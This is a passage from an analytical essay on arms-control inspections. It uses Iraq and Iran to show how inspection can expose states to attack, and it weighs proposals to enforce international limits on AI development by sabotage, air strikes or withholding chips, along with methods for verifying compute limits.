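The security requirement sets a maximum level of monitoring, above which A would learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than this maximum, no level of inspection works and the two states arm. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because B could accept enough monitoring to make cheating hopeless.

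They test the theory on three periods. On Iraq they rely largely on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to see them, but he also lived there while the CIA was backing plots against him. The same service concealed the weapons and protected him. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places of this sort, and on captured tapes officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

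Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspection. Britain wanted to hide its military weakness rather than any cheating. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover that stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", and ministers feared that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

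In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty succeeded after American negotiators settled for continuous access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

This evidence is strong on what officials worried about but weaker on how often the worry decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman note that the three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how much of that spending the trade-off caused. They also write that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections "not because it had something to hide", which is too sweeping for the early 1990s, when by their own account Iraq was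 still concealing its weapons programmes.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues instead that hostile states will not limit the weapons that matter to their goals. It adds that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This reluctance matters for the model because the reward S deters cheating only if A really withdraws it. A more hopeful review of past agreements in War on the Rocks found that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. It also accepts that each agreement has to balance transparency against secrecy.

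Openness also carries risks other than military danger. The United States, for example, rejected a proposed way of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it might expose companies' proprietary information (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out the main problem of 2003 because its inspectors can miss cheating but never accuse an honest state. They concede in a footnote that frequent false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain. They suggest using a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying, but acknowledge that the United States reportedly penetrated UNSCOM.

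They judged that inspections of reactors and centrifuge plants under the 2015 Iran deal posed little risk to Iran, whereas access to military bases could have given the United States targeting information. That judgment looks weaker now, since the centrifuge plants were among the main targets of the Israeli and American bombing in 2025.

### Whether other states drew back

If attacks on inspected states frighten other states, some of those states should become slower to accept new inspections. The best available measure is how quickly states accept the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* lists when each state signed its protocol and when it came into force, up to the end of 2024.

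The list shows 143 protocols in force. It no longer gives the original dates for 13 newer members of the European Union, which later moved to the EU's joint protocol. Of the other 130 states, 20 had a protocol in force when the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, and 110 brought one into force later. These counts exaggerate the change, because 14 EU members had signed in 1998 and brought their protocol into force together on 30 April 2004.

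Signatures are a better guide to what governments wanted. Among the 130 and the few states that have signed without ratifying, 25 signed from 1999 to 2002, 11 signed between the invasion and the end of 2003, and 36 signed from 2004 to 2007. Including the missing EU members would raise the 1999 to 2002 figure somewhat, but there is no sign of a fall after the invasion.

Some of the new signatories of the Additional Protocol had reason to fear the United States. Cuba signed in September 2003, Iran in December and Libya the following March. Iran never ratified its protocol, but in 2003 it apparently thought refusing to sign was more dangerous than signing. An invasion can frighten a government into admitting inspectors as well as into keeping them out.

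The figures after the 2025 strikes are much less informative. IAEA (2025) counted 144 additional protocols in force on 30 June 2025, only a week after American bombers hit Fordow. EEAS (2026), the EU's diplomatic service, congratulated Saint Vincent and the Grenadines on bringing one into force in 2025, and Guinea and Somalia on doing so in 2026. None of the three has a nuclear industry that could be a target. Even before the strikes, only one to three states a year had joined since 2016, because most of the willing ones had joined earlier.

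Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 47 states, including Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, that had a basic safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol at the end of 2024. The model protocol dates from 1997, so their reluctance predates the bombing of Iran, although the bombing may make it harder to change their minds. Turkey, which borders both Iraq and Iran, has had a protocol in force since 2001.

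Before the strikes, Saudi Arabia had been moving towards more inspection. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* records that the country gave up its small quantities protocol that year, which had exempted it from most inspections because it held little nuclear material. A later refusal to go further would therefore be better evidence that the strikes discouraged cooperation than anything it has done so far.

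Egypt responded to the strikes on Iran by proposing, at the IAEA General Conference in September 2025, that every state in the Middle East accept full safeguards and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gulf Times' *IAEA adopts resolution on safeguards for all nuclear facilities in Middle East* reports that 120 countries backed the resolution. Egypt has made this demand for decades, aiming it at Israel, the only state in the region outside the treaty. In July 2025 the BRICS summit, chaired by Brazil, issued a declaration that condemned the strikes, objected that they had hit sites under full IAEA safeguards, and called for safeguards to be upheld even in war.

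At the treaty's 2026 review conference, European governments were still promoting the Additional Protocol. The EU describes the protocol as part of the current verification standard and cites a joint working paper on strengthening safeguards that went to the conference. This shows what supporters of inspection want, but it doesn't show whether reluctant states have become more reluctant.

Governments' private calculations are hard to judge from their public statements, and a government that has become warier may show it only by answering inspectors' questions more slowly. Accepting inspection also does not protect a state from other dangers. The United Arab Emirates has had an Additional Protocol since 2010. In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that a drone strike on 17 May had damaged an electrical installation at the country's Barakah nuclear power station and forced the station to use diesel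 generators (IAEA, 2026).

### Rival explanations

Much of the obstruction came from states that had violations to hide. UNIDIR notes that none of the eight states whose breaches came before the Board had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. North Korea kept inspectors out of two disguised sites before anyone had bombed a state over an inspectors' report, and Iran cleaned up its secret sites long before 2025. But hiding violations is a poor explanation for why Iran closed reactors and laboratories to inspectors in 2026, only months after opening them, and it does not explain why Iraq guarded its palaces after it had given up its weapons.

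Many states also use access to bargain. North Korea admitted inspectors in 1994 and 2007 in return for fuel and other benefits, and Iran reduced access in 2021 to get sanctions lifted. Outside the IAEA, according to Wasil and colleagues, Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. When he announced the suspension, President Vladimir Putin also complained that the West wanted to inspect air bases that it was helping Ukraine to attack. But Ukraine first struck those bases in December 2022, four months after Russia had stopped the inspections. Putin's fear may have been real by February 2023, and it gave him a respectable reason for a decision he had already made.

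Domestic politics can make a state more or less willing to admit inspectors. In May 1992 Romania's new government reported secret laboratory work done in 1985 under the dictatorship it had replaced, and asked for a special inspection. Syria's new leaders did much the same with Assad's chemical weapons. A government loses little by exposing its predecessor's secrets. *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a later book by Vaynman, argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest can open the way to arms control, according to New Books Network's summary. In Iran, domestic politics had the opposite effect, as parliament wrote the laws that restricted inspectors in 2020 and 2025.

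War damage explains why inspectors lost access in the first weeks after the June 2025 strikes, but not why Iran failed to send its written report on the bombed plants. On 29 January 2026 the Agency warned Iran that without such reports and access, the Agency would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted (IAEA, 2026). The Board had made a similar finding the day before Israel first attacked. The bombing had buried the evidence Iran would need to disprove a second such finding, and Iran was refusing to let anyone look for it.

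## Proposals to enforce AI limits by sabotage or military strikes

No international body inspects AI development yet, but some writers have proposed limits on it that governments would enforce by sabotage or air strikes. These writers want to prevent artificial superintelligence, a system much more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. They fear that its makers would lose control of it, or that one state would use it to dominate the others. Companies train the most advanced AI systems on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which are so large and hot that both inspectors and bombers could find them fairly easily.

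Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made an early proposal of this kind in Time magazine in 2023. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how rival states could deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, published in November 2025 for MIRI's governance team.

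| Proposal | Who decides that a state has crossed the line | Standard of proof | Response | What inspected sites gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's article | Governments, from their own intelligence | An intelligence report that a country outside the agreement is building a large cluster of chips | Air strike | Nothing, as he does not mention inspections |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Each rival for itself | The rival's belief that a project threatens it | Sabotage, and bombing as a last resort | A chance to reassure rivals, but no immunity |
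| Scher and colleagues | Any member for itself, with a review afterwards | "Credible evidence" | Cyberattack, seizure of chips or military action, as a last resort | An attack must end once the coalition certifies that the activity has stopped |

### Air strikes on states outside an agreement

Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, lower the cap over time and track every chip sold. He allowed no exceptions for governments or armed forces. In a passage that Vice quoted, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence indicated that a country refusing to take part was building a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs, the long computations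 that produce new AI systems. Vice objected that he was asking readers to fear a hypothetical extinction more than the nuclear war his measures were likely to cause.

Inspectors would have little to do under this plan, because members would have no large clusters left and a country outside the agreement would have no duty to let anyone in. An intelligence service would therefore be the only judge of what a building contained. In 2003 Western intelligence agencies reported mobile biological laboratories in Iraq, and UNMOVIC looked for them and found none. A similar mistake about a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could have far worse consequences.

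### Sabotage of rival projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to get far ahead in AI can expect its rivals to wreck the attempt. They would begin with covert sabotage, move to overt cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if these failed.

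Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, so each rival has to judge for itself what the project will lead to. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) wrote that states would disrupt such projects "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats". This is a much lower standard than the legal test of imminence, because a mistaken perception would also meet it. They argue that seeking total dominance through AI is itself the aggressive act, that disrupting it is self-defence, and that the law should change to reflect this, though they concede that few people see it that way yet.

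*Superintelligence Strategy* names one activity that would clearly warrant sabotage, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with no human involvement. Otherwise it defends vague limits. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Vague limits may well keep a cautious state far from crossing them. They are much less useful to a state that wants to clear itself by admitting inspectors, because it cannot know what the inspectors would have to confirm.

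Under MAIM, rivals can use inspections to reassure one another, and the threat of sabotage gives each of them leverage to demand access. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not promise that a data centre will be safe once inspectors have cleared it. They also advise states not to fortify data centres, since rivals could take that as preparation for a bid for dominance. A government that followed this advice would leave its most valuable sites visible to rivals and vulnerable to attack.

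The three men deny advocating attacks and present MAIM largely as a description of how powerful states would behave anyway. This is only partly convincing. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the version of the argument published in Time, calls on the United States to warn its rivals clearly about destabilising AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts".

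### A draft treaty that permits military action

The MIRI draft sets out procedures in far more detail. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the limit to train its DeepSeek-V3 model. Within 120 days, each member would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips into declared buildings and register the chips' locations. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Scher and colleagues want the chips in fewer places partly because other states could then watch and disable them more easily.

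The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council that acts by consensus. A member that suspected another would first ask for an explanation, due within five days, and could then request a challenge inspection of the suspect site. If both Council members agreed, the suspected state would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each state would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. The Council could also decide that a state had violated the agreement, and then demand more monitoring, make it give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

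Under Article XII, however, any member could take a Protective Action without waiting for the Council. It would need "credible evidence" that a state, whether or not it was a member, was developing superintelligence in breach of the limits or was about to. It could then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or use military force. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, follow milder measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker would publish its targets and conditions for stopping, and could not use the attack to annex territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards.

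Scher and colleagues do not define credible evidence, but Article II of their MIRI draft requires members to assume that any unauthorised AI development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, which makes an attacker's case much easier to prove. Members would infer a forbidden purpose from the size of a computation, whereas Carlson would not let the IAEA's Board infer a weapons purpose from unexplained nuclear material. There is a serious reason for the rule, since nobody can reliably predict before training what a system will be able to do. But a state accused of exceeding the limit could not defend itself by showing that its purpose was harmless.

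As the draft is worded, the consensus rule would also prevent the Council from finding the United States or China in violation, or censuring an attack by either, without that country's consent. No other member would have this protection. On the IAEA's Board, by contrast, the United States has only one of 35 votes.

The legal basis is weak as well. Scher and colleagues invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that the danger may develop so quickly that states have to act first. But a treaty cannot remove the Charter's protection from states that never joined the treaty. Even between treaty members, the Charter takes priority under Article 103, though an attacker could argue that the target had consented in advance.

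The draft cites the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in June 2025 as precedents, but notes that a precedent shows only that something is feasible, not that it works. Its commentary on Article XII does not mention that Iraq kept disarmament inspectors out for almost four years after the 1998 bombing, or that Iran has barred inspectors from its bombed plants.

The draft does give inspected states one protection. A Protective Action must end without delay once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, so inspectors could help end an attack, a power the IAEA has never had. They could not prevent one, because a member could rely on its own evidence even if inspectors had found nothing wrong. The United States and its allies did much the same in 2018 when they bombed the research centre at Barzah in Syria. Leaving the agreement would not protect a state either, because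 it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or destroy its large clusters, and Article XII would still apply to it.

### Whether the threat would bring inspectors in

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not "rush to implement verification mechanisms without a strong cause", and that the threat of sabotage supplies one. They also think wary rivals would reject any halt in development that they could not enforce. Scher and colleagues also consider deterrence essential to their proposed agreement. They point out that other arms control treaties leave the threat of force unspoken. They prefer to write it down so that governments know what to expect and the treaty can set rules against its misuse.

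Iraq in 2002 and Syria in 2013 both admitted inspectors under threat of attack, which gives these proposals some historical support. But a threat gives a state reason to admit inspectors only if refusing them is more dangerous. MAIM is weak on this point because rivals could disbelieve a favorable report and attack anyway.

The comparison with Iran does not support Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. They published it in September 2025, three months after the American bombing, when the IAEA had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Force may have set back Iran's nuclear programme, but it reduced verification.

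At RAND, an American research organisation, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, responded to the MAIM paper in the month it came out. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that even a credible threat might not deter, because a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose that Borland needs another $10 billion to finish a project that would be worth $100 billion to it, and that its rivals would manage to destroy the project with probability s. Stopping now is worth nothing. Continuing is worth, in billions of dollars,

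(1 − s) × 100 − 10

This is positive unless s is above 90 per cent, so even sabotage that would probably work does not deter Borland. If the attack would also do $100 billion of other damage, continuing is worth 90 − 200s, and Borland should stop once s passes 45 per cent. To deter Borland, its rivals must either be almost certain of wrecking the project or threaten much wider destruction. Near-certainty requires Borland's data centres to remain vulnerable to attack, and a threat of wider destruction is hard to distinguish from a threat of war.

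Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. Small early attacks would show how seriously rivals took the matter, and a state determined to continue would have to divert money from research to defences. If it refused every demand for transparency, its rivals would at least know what it intended. This last inference is risky because, as Iraq in the 1990s and Iran today show, a government may keep inspectors away from a site for several reasons at once, and an enemy will tend to assume the worst one.

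Another objection is that states may act on bad intelligence. Rehman and colleagues warn that a state could strike too early because it misread a rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress, and that this is harder than its authors admit. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but say it comes from racing towards superintelligence, not from MAIM. They are probably right that rivals would be tempted to strike in any case, but a doctrine that treats suspicion as enough to justify a strike may make the temptation harder to resist.

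MAIM's critics and defenders also disagree about how much time there would be to check. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, worries instead that a recursion could run its course in days or weeks and leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. If Abecassis is right, the MIRI draft's own procedure could be too slow, because five days for an explanation and another for access might use up most of the time available. To avoid this, the draft would ban training well below the level it treats as dangerous and let states skip the milder steps in an emergency. An attack would rest more on one government's suspicion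 if there were less time to check.

A state that feared an attack could also hide its chips or spread them out. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be difficult, because the data centres needed for the most advanced AI are too big and too hot to bury easily. The MIRI draft allows small clusters to stay outside the declared buildings. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week for a run of 10²² FLOP, so reaching the 10²⁴ limit would take about two years. But they cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips could match the two-year run in about four weeks. This is why the draft also bans research into better training methods, and checks the ban by interviewing researchers and placing auditors in some organisations. Dispersal would therefore make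 inspections more intrusive and air strikes less useful.

Stronger defences could also increase the danger. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of ballistic attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

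Some of the RAND critics have suggested other approaches. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient, which is nearly the opposite of leaving data centres exposed. It draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state that could survive an attack would have less to lose by showing inspectors where its data centres were. But it could also break an agreement with less fear of the consequences, which is what MAIM is meant to prevent.

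### Enforcement by withholding chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a non-military penalty. An International AI Agency would check whether each country regulates its most advanced AI properly. Under a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, a country without the agency's certificate could not import advanced AI chips. Governments could also stop companies that refused oversight from accumulating the chips needed for the largest training runs.

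Under this scheme, the agency would make the finding, and would judge a country's regulation instead of guessing its intentions. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, so a country would gain by admitting the agency's auditors. Wasil and colleagues found the same inducement in existing treaties, since the IAEA helps its members with nuclear energy and the OPCW helps its members with peaceful chemistry. But withholding a benefit works only if the state badly wants it. North Korea left the IAEA in 1994, three days after the Agency cut off most of its assistance.

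Chips are probably worth more to most governments than the IAEA's technical assistance, and few companies can supply them. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods on the main list of nuclear export controls, while one to three companies dominate many steps in making advanced AI chips. A state that was refused a certificate would therefore struggle to buy chips elsewhere.

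An import ban would be weakest against the countries that matter most, the United States and China. The United States and its allies control most of the chip supply, so nobody could easily withhold chips from Washington, and China makes some of its own. A ban also does nothing about chips that a country already has. Scher and colleagues raise this problem about any plan that tracks only new chips, because the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored. Belfield adds that his proposals would make much less sense if advanced AI stopped requiring huge amounts of computing power.

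The MIRI draft offers the same inducement before it provides for force. Members could keep using their chips under supervision, and other countries would get none. The two plans differ in how they would deal with a state that forgoes imported chips and keeps using those it has. Belfield's agency would have little left to withhold from that state, but its refusal of a certificate would be public. A hostile government could cite the refusal to justify an air strike, as Israel cited a finding by the IAEA Board, which has no power to use force.

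## What AI inspectors would learn and how it could be kept from attackers

Some AI developers already let outsiders examine their systems. Belfield (2024) describes a network of public institutes that ten countries and the European Union formed to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's institute has also run a pilot programme of confidential safety tests with the American company Anthropic. This pilot is the nearest thing yet to foreign inspection, but Anthropic took part voluntarily, and evaluators can test a model without visiting the building that houses it.

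No government appears to have admitted another state's inspectors to check limits on AI. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have so far agreed only to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They announced the dialogue in September 2026 and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence", or "SI", is the Trump administration's term for AI. The two governments published almost the same text, but China wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "SI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

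The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in control. On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a move China opposed. President Xi Jinping called for coordination against AI safety risks when he met Trump in Shenzhen three days later, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI. The two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s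 best option to contain chip row*.

Evidence on how states would treat AI inspectors is indirect. It comes from nuclear and chemical inspections, and from research on monitoring equipment that mostly does not exist yet.

### What each method reveals

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres. Some, such as satellite pictures, need no permission from the suspected state, while others need access to its buildings or special features in its chips. The table covers the main methods. Its last three columns are inferences, because nobody is known to have used inspectors' information to attack a data centre.

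| Method | What inspectors learn | Use to a bomber | Use to a saboteur | Use to a hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Location, outline and cooling equipment | Where to aim | Where the outdoor equipment stands | Little |
| Power data | Size of the site and how busy it is | Which sites matter most | How much power the site depends on | When a large run is under way |
| Chip counts | Number, type and location of chips | A list of sites, including small ones | Where new chips arrive | Which chips to find flaws in |
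| On-site visits | Floor plan, cabling, guards and staff | Which hall holds the chips | Weak points, routines and names | Where the network can be reached |
| Records of training runs | Code, data and amount of computation | How near a project is to a limit | When damage would cost most | The developer's most valuable methods |
| Model tests | What the system can do | A reason to attack, but no address | Little | Gaps in the model's safeguards |

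Large data centres are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100 chips draw. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, which look out of place beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In one test, a program that searches satellite pictures found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

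The research organisation Epoch AI has used satellite pictures, permits and company documents to compile a public map of the largest sites. These hold about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch has counted worldwide. A powerful state's intelligence services presumably know of many more. An inspectorate's register would still help an attacker, because it would list the smaller and less visible sites together, with the number of chips at each.

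Baker and colleagues accept that an adversary could use such a list to choose military targets. They reply that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their nuclear bases, and that states can reduce the danger through deterrence and shielding. But each superpower could have answered an attack with nuclear weapons, and most countries that host data centres could not. Shielding would also go against Hendrycks and his co-authors' advice not to fortify data centres.

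A data centre's interior is more sensitive than its address. Inspectors who walk through one learn where the power and cooling lines enter, how guards check visitors and who runs the site. An attacker would need little of this to bomb a data centre, since most stand above ground, unlike the enrichment plant at Fordow, but would need much more of it for sabotage. Interviews with researchers would also show an enemy which people a project depends on, which is a serious risk given that Israel has killed Iranian nuclear scientists.

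Records of what the chips are doing would be the most sensitive information. Under Baker and colleagues' plan, developers would have to declare their training code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system). A hacker who copied the weights would have the system itself, whereas an inspector who memorises the layout of an enrichment plant does not get its uranium. Baker and colleagues therefore want computers to check the declarations without showing them to people.

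Inspectors need to see less if the rule is simple. Baker and colleagues point out that to enforce a cap on the number of chips a state may own, inspectors need only check for undeclared clusters and don't need to know what the chips do. A rule against dangerous models requires some way of examining the models. A cap would therefore better protect developers' secrets, but it would still produce a list of sites that an attacker could target.

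### How AI differs from the nuclear case

An accused state could dispute an AI finding more easily than a nuclear one. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and particles of them remained at Iranian sites years after the work had ended. Forbidden computation leaves no such residue, so inspectors would have to reconstruct it from logs, power readings and the developer's own records.

Those records could mislead them. An inspector can re-run part of a declared training run to check whether it produces the declared weights, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it may be impossible to know whether a different run could have led to the same weights. Power meters give only approximate totals, so a small forbidden run could fall within the margin of error. Even when a test result is correct, governments can disagree about whether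 the model's score makes it dangerous.

Chips also raise the old problem of items "unaccounted for". Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave something like a million chips with no known owner. They conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. An honest inspectorate would have to report that gap, and a hostile government could then describe the missing chips as a secret data centre.

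Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspect site more closely, then use more intrusive methods, which could end with foreigners reading the developer's code. In an emergency they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Each step might clear an innocent state, but the inspectors would also learn more from it, and a state that stopped cooperating halfway would look guilty.

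In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect arms control to be hardest for technologies that meet two conditions. The first is that military and civilian versions look alike, so inspectors have to look closely to find a violation. The second is that armed forces and civilian industry both use the technology widely, so a close look exposes many unrelated secrets. AI largely meets both conditions, since the same chips can train a medical model or a military one. But a limit on the size of training runs partly avoids the first problem, because inspectors can measure a run without knowing what it is for.

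### Nuclear-armed states and small hosts

Fear of attack would not weigh equally on every state. Under the formula for admitting inspectors, a government compares the benefit V with the extra loss it expects from attack if it lets them in. AI inspection needs one more term. Let p be the chance that inspections lead to the theft of a model or to hidden sabotage, and C the loss from it. Admitting inspectors is better if

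V > (a1 × L1) − (a0 × L0) + (p × C)

Suppose now that Arland has nuclear weapons and several leading AI companies. The chance that anyone bombs it is 0.1 per cent with or without inspectors. Being bombed would cost it $2,200 billion if it had admitted inspectors and $2,000 billion if it had not. Losing a model to thieves would cost it $100 billion.

Borland has no nuclear weapons and hosts data centres for foreign companies, so the theft of a model would cost it only $10 billion. As before, an attack would cost it $50 billion if it had admitted inspectors and $40 billion if it had not. Borland puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent if it admits inspectors, because an enemy could use their findings, and at 5 per cent if it refuses. Both states would gain $3 billion from admission, and p is 5 per cent except where the table lists another value. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

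| Case | Extra loss from attack | Loss from theft or sabotage | Total | Choice when V = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arland, ordinary inspections | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 | Refuse |
| Arland, secrets better protected (p = 2%) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | Admit |
| Borland, ordinary inspections | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Refuse |
| Borland, secrets better protected (p = 2%) | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | Refuse |
| Borland, attack less likely after admission (a1 = 8%) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Admit |

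Better protection of secrets persuades Arland but not Borland, which needs a reason to think that admitting inspectors will not get it bombed. Most technical research on AI verification addresses Arland's worry. This makes sense because the United States and China, which lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons, but they cannot rely on those weapons to deter a hacker or saboteur they may never identify.

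### Designs that would limit what attackers gain

| Design | Does it protect targeting information? | Does it stop an attacker using a verdict? | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment that both sides check | Partly | No | US–Soviet missile inspections, but not AI |
| Cryptographic proof of chip use | It protects code and models, but not locations | No | Pilot tests and plans |
| Managed access | Partly, inside buildings | No | Chemical and nuclear treaties, but not AI |
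| Ban on intelligence staff | Partly | No | UN inspections in Iraq after 1999 |
| Separation of finding from enforcement | No | Hardly | The IAEA, whose finding Israel cited |
| No-attack pledge | No, but it limits the danger | Yes, if the parties keep it | India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed |

START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, is a precedent for equipment that both sides check. According to Baker, the host escorted inspectors throughout a visit, supplied some of their equipment and examined the rest. The inspectors could test the instruments against known standards to check for tampering by the host.

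Baker and colleagues would apply the same idea to network taps, which copy data passing between chips, and to sensors that record power use. The two sides would first agree on a simple, published design that every party uses. The host would watch the devices being made, scan them and take some apart. The host would also keep them off the internet and limit what they could send. The inspectors would seal the devices and return at random to look for tampering.

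These precautions address the charge that American technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations. But Iraqis had often taken the stations apart, so if the charge was true, opening a device does not always reveal what is in it. Baker and colleagues think the complex chips that would analyse the data would be much harder to scan fully than simple sensors.

Cryptographic proof would let inspectors check how a state uses its chips without seeing the work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a procedure that works roughly as follows:

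1. Optical splitters copy the signals on every cable that carries data into or out of the data centre.
2. A device turns the copied data into hashes, short codes that work like fingerprints. Anyone can check whether a file matches its hash, but cannot in practice work back from the hash to the file.
3. Later, an auditor picks some of the hashes and asks the operator for the data behind them.
4. The operator sends that data to a secure facility, which confirms the match and checks whether the work complied with the agreement.

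An operator that had secretly trained a model would struggle to send it out through the tapped cables without leaving a hash. A further device would remove signals hidden in the timing of messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months, but the design is unproven. In an older proposal that Belfield describes, the auditor would send challenges to random chips and learn only whether each chip is in use.

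Limiting how much information leaves the secure facility protects a model from theft much better than it protects a building's location from attackers. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If inspectors received one yes-or-no answer a day, leaking the whole model would take about three billion years. The coordinates of a building, accurate to ten metres, fit into 43 such answers.

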